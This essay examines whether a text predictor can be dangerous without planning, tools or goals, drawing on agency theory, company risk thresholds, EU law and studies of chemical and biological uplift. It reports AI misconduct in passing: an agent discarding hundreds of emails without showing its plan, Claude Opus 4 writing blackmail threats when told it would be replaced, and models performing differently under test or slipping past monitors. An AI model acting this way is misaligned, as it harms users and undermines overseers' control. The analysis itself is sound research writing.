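# Whether a Language Model Needs Planning, Tools or Goals Before It Is Dangerous

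## The claim that a text predictor cannot be dangerous

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, as do programs that write software, browse the web or sort email. Many people doubt that a language model could be dangerous by itself. They argue that it only continues text, has no aims, cannot plan and cannot affect anything outside the chat window. On this view, danger begins when engineers add those abilities. Engineers have been adding them for some time. In March 2023, OpenAI gave ChatGPT plugins, which connected it to outside services. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a plugin through which ChatGPT could add items to a grocery order.

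Whether this claim is true depends partly on the kind of harm. A person may use a system to do harm (misuse), a system may do harm that nobody intended (accident), or it may act against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse (loss of control). It also depends on the language model, because the popular summary that a language model just predicts the next word fits some models much better than others.

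### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the text into tokens and turns each into numbers. The model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes the tokens so far and calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "She put the kettle on the", it might give "stove" a probability of 0.5 and "table" 0.1, with the remaining 0.4 divided among all the other tokens (the figures are invented).

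One run of the formula yields one set of probabilities, and so one token. To get a paragraph, ordinary software around the model picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. Programmers call the picking "sampling". The loop continues until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

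P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, is the most useful spokesman for the doubters because he explains the mechanism before he draws conclusions from it. In the podcast series *AI Reality Check*, Newport (2026) emphasizes that the network's weights stay the same throughout a reply, so it has no changeable memory and starts afresh for each word. But the probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens already chosen. If a reply begins with a list of steps, that list influences everything that follows.

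A model's weights are set by training, which has stages. In the first stage, a training program runs the model over an enormous quantity of existing text and checks, at each position, what probability p the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log p, which is zero if p is 1, about 0.7 if p is one half, and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times. The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model continues documents. Given a quiz question, it may continue with the answer or with nine more questions, since many web pages are lists of quiz questions.

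Developers rarely sell a base model as it stands. They first train it further on examples of instructions paired with good replies, using the same method on different text. Then they train it on rewards. The model generates whole replies and something scores them: a person, a second model built to imitate people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program raises the probability of the tokens in replies that scored well and lowers it for tokens in the other replies.

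In reward training, there is no actual next word to check the model's prediction against. The finished model is still a text predictor in the limited sense that it returns a probability for each token and software samples from those probabilities in a loop. But the probabilities no longer estimate how an existing document continues, because they also reflect which continuations led to high scores. "It only predicts the next word" therefore describes a base model well but a current product poorly. Steven Adler (2026), a former OpenAI safety researcher, made this argument in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*.

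The journalist Kelsey Piper is harsher, calling the "next word" line "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are seldom false as worded but still mislead. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, she compares how a pure text predictor and a present-day chatbot respond when asked who was president in 1880. She objects mainly to people using the line to dismiss warnings that AI systems might act on their own against human interests. She seems right that it doesn't justify dismissing them, though this doesn't show that the warnings are correct. The line leaves out that developers trained the model on rewards, but you would still have to find out whether the model plans or pursues anything.

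### Model and system

A model on its own is a file of numbers. It does nothing until software runs it, and what can happen next depends on that software. Newport's podcast describes how AI agents work. A person writes an ordinary program, with no machine learning in it, that sends the model a description of a situation and a request for a plan. The model returns text. If the first step in that text is to search an inbox for messages from a certain name, the program runs the search and may then send the model the result and a request for the next step. CSET described the same arrangement in early 2024, using the common term "scaffolding" for the software that interprets the model's text as commands and executes them.

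A system consists of a language model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions and the people connected to it. Many arguments about danger confuse the model with the system. For example, many systems built around a language model can send an email, even though no language model can do so alone.

### The four components of an agent

The doubters think a text predictor lacks, roughly, agency. In their essay *Decomposing Agency* (July 2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas give the clearest list of what agency involves. They expect an agent to have four features, and illustrate each with a person making tea. The person has a goal, which is a cup of tea. The person also has situational awareness, an understanding of the world that bears on the goal, such as where they are, where the kettle is and what making tea takes. The third feature is planning capacity, the ability to choose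 actions that further the goal, such as going downstairs and putting the kettle on. The fourth is implementation capacity, the ability to act, which here means having hands and legs.

A human has all four components in one body, perhaps tangled together. The essay's main point is that this need not be true of agents in general. Separate parts can supply the components, with some kind of scaffolding to connect them, and people arrange their affairs this way all the time. The table shows the tea-maker and four cases adapted from the essay in which the components are split between parts.

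| Arrangement | Goals | Situational awareness | Planning | Capacity to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes tea | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| A person asks a chatbot for a plan and follows it | Person | Person | Chatbot | Person |
| A doctor runs tests and prescribes treatment to follow at home | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Patient |
| An employer hires someone to build a website | Employer | Mostly the employer | Employee | Employee |
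| A doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes | Patient | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

A system with no goals of its own can therefore plan. Google Maps, a narrow example, plans routes to destinations its users choose. In an agent built on a language model, the goal is often just a sentence that someone has typed.

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas offer this as a way of thinking and make no strong claims about how easy such systems are to build. About a year later, one of them wrote that the essay raises many more questions than it answers. A commenter on *Decomposing Agency* also questioned the clean division, arguing that capable agents make plans to find things out, which ties awareness to goals and to the capacity to act. Parts that somebody has combined will therefore probably work less well than parts that developed together. That seems a fair point about performance,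 but the list can still be used to ask which parts a given system has and where it gets them.

### The argument in premises

With the four components in hand, the doubters' case comes out as a short argument:

1. Serious harm requires goals, planning capacity, situational awareness and the capacity to act.
2. A text predictor lacks at least one of these.
3. So a text predictor is not dangerous until someone adds what is missing.

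Newport comes closest to stating the whole claim. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, written in 2024, he argued that planning requires simulating the future, which language models can't do because they pass information forward through a fixed network with no way to go back and explore alternatives. However large they grow, "they can't perform true planning". He then asked whether this keeps the world safe from a real HAL 9000, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001*, and answered "Not necessarily", because other kinds of program can simulate the future and engineers were joining them to language models. In a later essay, *When it Comes to AI*, he argued that language models also lack goals, writing that a deployed model cannot "want" anything to happen and "doesn't plot or plan or learn."

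Others have asserted only the second premise. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (Communications of the ACM), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati saw nothing in the training or use of these models to suggest "any type of principled reasoning". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a gap closer to situational awareness, calling the models "incapable of understanding due to their lack of generative world models" in a 2023 paper that Dean W. Ball quotes in *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (The New Atlantis). Neither man was discussing danger in those passages, so it would be wrong to cite them for the conclusion.

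All three were judging models that are now old, and Newport's reasoning was flawed even at the time. A reader replied under his 2024 essay that the network runs straight through for a single token, but each token then goes back in as input, so the whole process does contain a loop. One can ask ChatGPT to write out a plan and then carry it out step by step. The reply doesn't prove that models plan well, but it does mean that nobody can rule out planning from the architecture alone, and that experiments have to settle the question.

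The argument also has a logical weakness that would remain even if all its factual claims were true. The word "until" suggests that a system becomes dangerous once it has all four components. If harm requires all four, a system with only three is safe, but a system with all four isn't necessarily dangerous. A thermostat-like program with a modest goal and a short reach might have a little of each without being dangerous. Adding the missing component removes one reason to think a system is safe, but doesn't establish how dangerous the system is.

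The other, more serious weakness is that the argument does not distinguish the model from the system it is part of. If the first premise means that all four components must be present somewhere among the software and people involved, it is fairly plausible, but a user or a scaffold may have whichever component the model lacks. If it means that the model itself must have all four, the model's shortcomings matter a great deal, but the premise needs a defence. It is hard to see what that defence would be, since a forged letter can do harm without having any goals.

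### Three strengths of the claim

People who call text predictors harmless may be claiming any of three things, and the evidence bears on each differently.

The strongest version of the claim is that a text predictor cannot do serious harm of any kind. One clear case of serious misuse or accident would refute it. Few people who have thought about the matter seem to believe it, although the slogan that a model "just predicts the next word" often gives the impression that they do.

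A more moderate claim is that a text predictor does no serious harm unless a person misuses it, in which case the user is to blame. Refuting this would require an accident in which someone acts in good faith on what a model wrote and serious harm results.

The most modest claim is that a text predictor will not cause a loss of control. The premise that harm requires the components of agency is most plausible here, because the usual stories of lost control are about systems that pursue something and get around the people in their way. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* divides Joe Carlsmith's well-known 2021 argument for such a catastrophe into the claim that advanced systems will be agentic and strategically aware, and the claim that such systems will disempower humanity. Carlsmith's argument does not apply to systems without agency, though there might be some other route to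 the same outcome.

Newport defends only the modest claim. His April 2026 podcast responded to a *Guardian* report on a study, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, that had counted nearly 700 cases of AI "scheming". In one case, an agent threw away or archived hundreds of emails without first showing its user the plan. Newport pointed out that the researchers had collected complaints posted on X, and that the complaints increased after the launch in late January of OpenClaw, a free kit for building one's own agents. He denied that anything was scheming: "There's no intentions in auto-regressive token production." He said that a model asked for a plan writes a story of what a plan would look like, without checking it against the goal or the rules, and that this makes such plans dangerous to execute. Losing hundreds of emails is a small harm, but it happened by accident and without a wrongdoer,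 so he has given up the two stronger claims, at least for text predictors that someone has connected to a computer.

In a test by the AI company Anthropic, the model Claude Opus 4 received fictional emails saying that engineers were about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In several runs, it wrote a blackmail threat. Newport argues that the prompt read like the opening of a science-fiction story about a rogue AI, and the model finished the story. He may be right about the cause, but it may not matter much to the engineer. If the software around the model sends whatever the model writes, the threat arrives whether it began as an intention or as a plausible next paragraph. The cause does matter for predicting when this will happen again and whether a system would persist when someone tried to stop it, and loss of control depends on that persistence.

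### Three ways to resist the argument

One can deny that harm needs the components at all. A reader of Newport's *When it Comes to AI* did so by drawing on the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that a thing needs only effects, not a mind, to have agency. On this view, even a static network has agency because people have to react to it and reorganise their work. This shows that the network has influence, which is much less than serious harm. A commenter under *Decomposing Agency* came closer to showing serious harm, with the example of a predictor wired to an actuator to hold some quantity steady, as a system that recommends content might do. The commenter suggested that, with enough optimising power, it could distort the world in harmful ways with no drive to preserve itself and little awareness of its situation. This is a thought experiment, and the system does have a target of sorts, but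 it has much less than the full set of four components.

One can also accept that harm needs the components but argue that prediction may already contain them. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that "predictor" describes how a system was shaped and leaves open what it computes. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, yet a monk can use his to take a vow of celibacy. Brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will deliver next, and a child learns addition because only addition reliably predicts how the teacher will finish "three plus three is". Alexander admits that he is oversimplifying. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, gives a harder example. To predict well how a physics professor answers a student's questions in an online transcript, a model needs to know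 some physics. These arguments establish that training on prediction can reward other abilities. They cannot establish which abilities a particular model has acquired, and a model that knows physics does not necessarily have goals.

The remaining reply is that something outside the model may supply whatever it lacks. In *Agents without Agency*, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle contest the assumption, common in AI research for decades, that agency is purely a property of an individual. They are criticizing the hype about ever more autonomous machines and don't side with those who fear a takeover, but their argument also weakens the case that a text predictor cannot be dangerous. If agency can belong to an arrangement of people and software, a list of what the model lacks tells us little about what the arrangement can do. Even a user with no help from engineers can provide goals, awareness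 and the capacity to act by typing in a goal, describing the circumstances and carrying out the reply, all without changing the model.

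## What "dangerous" means for an AI system

A thing is dangerous if there is a real possibility that it leads to serious harm under conditions we can state. A bottle of cyanide in a locked cupboard is dangerous even if nobody ever opens it. The conditions have to be part of the definition. Otherwise people can keep arguing about whether the cyanide is dangerous, because it hurts nobody while the cupboard stays locked but kills if someone puts it in a drink.

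Whether an AI system is dangerous depends on what it can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), what it is connected to and who uses it. A model may be able to write a threatening letter but almost never write one. Researchers use "affordance" for something a system can do only because of its connections and permissions, such as sending an email once it has access to an account. Users matter because a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question for different purposes. A new connection or a new user can make a harmless system dangerous without any change to the model's weights.

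"Serious" also needs a definition, because assessors set very different thresholds for it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them, reserves "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI adds that its other safety work covers many smaller harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), starts much lower, with harms to individuals and communities, and cites a public database of over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Its scale rises to catastrophes that affect about a tenth of humanity, and then to disasters from which humanity never recovers. Two people who agree on all the facts about ChatGPT can therefore disagree about whether it is dangerous, if one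 is thinking of a bad medical answer and the other of a pandemic.

### A poison, a loaded gun and a burglar

Goals and planning are not necessary for danger in the ordinary sense. Cyanide and a loaded gun on a kitchen table have neither, yet both are dangerous. The gun needs someone to pull the trigger, but a child can do that without meaning any harm. A burglar is also dangerous, and he has all four of the components that Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect in an agent: he wants the silver, knows the house, plans a way in and can carry out the theft. If the doubters' first premise means that the dangerous thing must itself have all the components, cyanide is a counterexample.

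Cyanide is dangerous without having goals, but goals affect which precautions work. Locking poison away is effective because poison can't look for another way out, whereas a burglar who finds the front door locked will try the back. Poison is therefore a fair model for misuse and accidents, but not for loss of control, in which a system gets around the people trying to stop it. Someone who claims only that a text predictor will not cause a loss of control can accept that cyanide is dangerous without goals.

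Language models are also harder to assess than poisons. Cyanide has one effect, and a toxicologist can measure the dose that produces it. A general-purpose model does different things for different requests, and its developers do not have the full list, parts of which may be discovered only months after the model is built. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it could perform much better when prompted to reason step by step.

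In another respect, the cyanide analogy overstates the danger of the models, because text doesn't act directly on a person as swallowed poison does. A reader or a program has to act on it first. The doubters are right that many steps lie between a page of instructions and a death, and that people usually have to carry them out.

### The 2023 list of dangerous capabilities

In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes called for developers to test models for extreme risks. They defined these as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social or political upheaval. They proposed separate tests for whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it would tend to use them harmfully.

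Their list has nine capabilities. A model might be good at hacking, deceiving people, persuading and manipulating them, or political strategy. It might help someone acquire weapons or build new AI systems. It might make long plans and adapt them to obstacles. It might have situational awareness, which for these researchers includes telling a test from real use. Or it might be able to spread by itself, by breaking out of its computer, earning money and paying for machines to run more copies.

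Of the three components that the doubters emphasize, only planning is among the paper's nine capabilities, and not all of the other eight depend on it. Goals are covered by the tests of propensity, which check whether a model pursues long-term goals that neither its developer nor its user gave it, seeks power or resists being shut down. Tools are missing from the list because Shevlane and colleagues deliberately left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the internet. But they recommended testing each model with and without tools, and testing it again before giving it new ones that could increase the risk. They also wrote that a user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a capability that the model lacks.

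"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, "*assuming* misuse and/or misalignment". (Misalignment here means that the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend.) This is a sensible way to decide which models need strong safeguards. However, it doesn't estimate how likely the harm is, and a model that is "highly dangerous" in this sense may never hurt anyone.

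The paper also leaves out risks from models that do important tasks incompetently, on the grounds that existing tests cover them. This excludes an agent that deletes the wrong emails, and would exclude a much worse accident of the same type. The list is evidence about misuse and loss of control, but it provides little evidence for or against the moderate claim that a text predictor does no serious harm unless someone misuses it.

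### What European law counts

The European Union's AI Act applies the legal label "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models and gives their developers extra duties. Under *Article 51*, a model can receive the label in two ways. It qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It also qualifies if the European Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

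A developer could pass the computation threshold with a base model that has never had a tool or an instruction. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, says the criteria for the Commission's own decisions include the training data, the number of users, the kinds of input and output, and "its level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". These are examples of factors in an overall assessment, so a model can get the label without autonomy or tools. In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in such a decision. The law therefore gives the doubters some support, since connecting a model to tools may tip a borderline case, but it does not require tools.

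The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, distinguishes a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, to meet the Code and a Californian law. It covers how OpenAI handles cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework and, unlike that framework, depends on legal thresholds for computation. One company can therefore use two definitions of danger at once, and they may not cover the same models.

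### Company thresholds

OpenAI closely tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. A risk belongs on this list only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, and its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same people could not have done the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.

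That last condition is about uplift, or how much more a person can do with a system than with the other means available. A simple version of the calculation is:

extra expected harm = number who try × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose that 1,000 people try to do something terrible, and that one would succeed without a model's help but five would succeed with it. The model is then responsible for four of the five successes. If it gave the same instructions as a library book and raised nobody's chances, it would be responsible for none, however alarming the instructions looked. Researchers have run trials with real people to measure this increase, which is called uplift.

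OpenAI defines up to two thresholds in each area. At "High", a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and before releasing it OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce that risk. At "Critical", a model creates a route to severe harm that has no real precedent, and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company similarly committed itself to stricter safeguards if its models passed certain capability levels, for example in biology that could help someone make dangerous weapons. The February 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* also recommends capability thresholds for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic separates known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). It revised the CB-2 definition in May 2026 to more closely match the threat it has in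 mind.

The table shows what the main thresholds require. "In practice" means that the threshold's wording does not mention tools, but it is hard to see how a model could cross the threshold without them.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Planning by the model | Tools | A goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biological and chemical, High | Give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | No | No | No |
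| OpenAI biological and chemical, Critical (either is enough) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | No | No | No |
| | Complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without human intervention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic CB-1 and CB-2 | Help to produce known (CB-1) or novel (CB-2) weapons | No | No | No |
| OpenAI cyber, High (either is enough) | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Yes | In practice | No |
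| | Automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | Some | In practice | No |
| OpenAI cyber, Critical (either is enough) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Yes | In practice | No |
| OpenAI self-improvement, High | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Some | In practice | No |
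| OpenAI self-improvement, Critical | Automate AI research fully | Yes | In practice | No |
| Anthropic AI research | Help to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Not specified | Not specified | No |

No threshold in the table requires the model to have a goal of its own. At the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI describes the model as acting "given only a high level desired goal", so a person has supplied the goal. Planning and tools matter mostly where the model would do work that a person now does. If the model only has to help a person do the work, a good enough answer in a chat window can be enough. The companies that build these systems expect severe harm to be possible without planning or tools, which counts against the claim that danger starts with them.

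The table is limited evidence, because a threshold reflects what a company has decided to prepare for. Goals may be missing from it partly because they are hard to test for. OpenAI tracks only risks that it can measure, and it is much easier to measure whether a model gives correct laboratory advice than whether it has a goal. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also divides up an earlier category called Model Autonomy. Self-improvement is now a tracked area, while the abilities to carry out long attacks without human direction and to survive and spread became "research categories". OpenAI studies these without the same formal thresholds because it thought that its accounts of how they would lead to harm were not yet mature.

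In two of its research categories, OpenAI considers what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. One is deliberately performing differently in tests than in real use. The other is undermining safeguards, for instance by hiding weaknesses in their code. OpenAI counts the ability to spread or resist shutdown whether a model uses it on instructions or on its own initiative.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is odd in a different way, because it concerns the speed of research, which depends on staff, computers and a succession of models, not just one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026. The first, a report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, said that Anthropic did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, though this was uncertain. In the second, the company told US regulators that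 it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner thinks that both statements can be true, which seems right. If so, testing a model is not enough to find out whether Anthropic has reached the threshold.

A recent proposal from OpenAI takes the opposite approach and would tie limits on AI partly to text prediction. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman want shared limits, based on perplexity and other tests, on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is e raised to the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have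 a perplexity of 2, and one that always gave it one hundredth would have a perplexity of 100.

If models with lower perplexity are generally more capable, then being very good at "only predicting the next word" is a warning sign. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman also argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, humans could lose control of a system that has no bad goal, but as InfoCom reports the argument, they don't describe how this would happen.

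### Whether safety belongs to the model

All the thresholds discussed so far, except the one for Anthropic's pace of research, treat danger as a property of the model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is mostly a mistake. In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, they argue that, with few exceptions, one cannot ask whether an AI model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

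Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models can write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of a phishing email can be ordinary, such as a note that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment or on the linked web page, and the model has no access to either. The only sure way to stop a model from helping with phishing would be to make it refuse to write emails.

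They find the same pattern with biological weapons. They argue that information on how to create pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most questions that come up during this work are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of not helping. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help with disinformation, because someone could have it summarize true news stories and then add the misleading context themselves.

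Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing no matter who wrote the message. A company that runs a model can also look back over hundreds of requests from an account, which is easier than judging each request as it arrives. AI as Normal Technology allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The argument is mainly about misuse, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it also applies, less strongly, to accidents in many cases.

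Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agreed with many of the points behind the slogan that AI safety is not a model property, but objected to the slogan itself. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb suggests a stronger reply. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and to whom, before anyone knows all the ways people will use it. If the developer cannot judge the context, it has to judge the model against the worst realistic contexts.

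Both positions can be tested on Astra, an OpenAI model that the company had to assess before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that "with the right tools and access", Astra can find previously unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

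Much of this fits what Narayanan and Kapoor say. Defenders look for unknown flaws too, and nothing in a piece of code shows whether the person asking Astra about it means to repair it or break in. Whether harm follows depends on who is asking, what the model can reach and how quickly someone fixes the flaw. The phrase "with the right tools and access" implies that the model alone is not enough. Several of the first precautions OpenAI described also changed the model's surroundings rather than the model itself. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, isolated the environments where staff tested it, and set up monitors that check its written reasoning and can have risky activity interrupted.

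But OpenAI could not have waited to see the context in which Astra would be used. In August, before the public was using Astra, the company had to decide what its own staff could connect it to. It could find out whether Astra would break into well-protected systems in some realistic setup. It had assessed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at only the High level. If two models have the same tools and the same user, and only one can break into such systems, the difference must be in the model.

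So the reply seems right about whether one can call a model dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem right about where most defences against misuse belong. Cyanide is toxic even before anyone swallows it, but we still prevent poisonings by locking the cupboard. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning if AI systems become able to automate a whole attack, from gathering information about the victim to hiding the traces. This assumes testers can discover what a model can do, at least with suitable tools, before criminals exploit it.

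They also judged in their essay that openly available models added little risk in the automated detection of security flaws, compared with existing models and other technology. The comparison was reasonable, but it covered the models of early 2024, so it is a poor guide to what a model like Astra would add.

Loss of control is the hardest case for the view that safety depends on context, because an isolated test environment is part of the context and a system that is good enough at hacking may be able to leave it. In its entry on cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework considers models that can also act for a long time without human direction. It warns that if such a model could get past the software that confines or monitors it, this could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

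## Harm from text alone

Researchers have examined whether a program that only outputs text or data can be dangerous, using cases from chemistry, biology and political persuasion. In each case, the program produced words or data, and people had to do everything else. If danger begins only with planning, tools and goals, such a program should be harmless no matter who reads its output.

### Forty thousand molecules

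In 2020, the organizers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how someone might misuse software like its own. The company's generative model, MegaSyn, proposes molecules that might make good medicines. To prepare the talk, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues had it propose poisons instead. They published the results in 2022, which Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes. In under six hours, MegaSyn proposed 40,000 substances, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX.

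MegaSyn is very unlike an agent. It does not plan how to make a substance, has no concept of a weapon and cannot order chemicals. Programs of this kind rank molecules by a score, which could be called a goal, but people chose it. Urbina told the magazine that the output looked much like the company's everyday work.

The 40,000 molecules were predictions. Urbina and Ekins felt uneasy enough to stop there, and nobody made or tested any of them. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, calls the molecules "highly toxic", which is more than anyone knows. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, more carefully places the hazard in how easily people redirected the software, however toxic any particular molecule turns out to be. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence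 scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice.

The study is therefore strong evidence against the idea that only an agent can produce dangerous information, but weak evidence that anyone is closer to having a weapon. It also involved professionals using a specialist program, so it doesn't show what a chatbot could do for an amateur.

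### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about amateurs comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. The models ran without the companies' usual safety filters.

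Each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence either way. The easiest core task was growing cells, which 68.8% of people with models completed, compared with 55.3% of those without. Chance could still plausibly explain that gap. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant.

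Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success in a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could lower the chance by about a quarter or more than double it. They made this calculation after seeing the results, which is a reason to trust it less than the main measure. People with models also got further through each task, even when they didn't finish it.

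The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out some hard parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it does not show that the successful participants could have carried out a whole project.

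Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, a researcher who helped run the trial writes that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several of them lowered their estimates of the risk. But the researcher also points out that such a trial measures the model and the user together, and that many of these users may have been slow to learn to use a model well. For example, 40% of them never uploaded a photograph of their work.

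One popular explanation of the result is tacit knowledge, meaning manual skill that nobody can learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a partly different one. With colleagues from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reviewed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One of the core tasks began with a choice that required data analysis but no manual skill. The trial's original figures suggested that 56 people in the group with models chose correctly and only 12 of them completed the task, which made manual skill look like the obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate that the original figures implied.

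The 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Still, bad advice from the models seems to account for part of the disappointing result, and it is easier to fix than poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with those models, so it is unknown how much they would help a novice.

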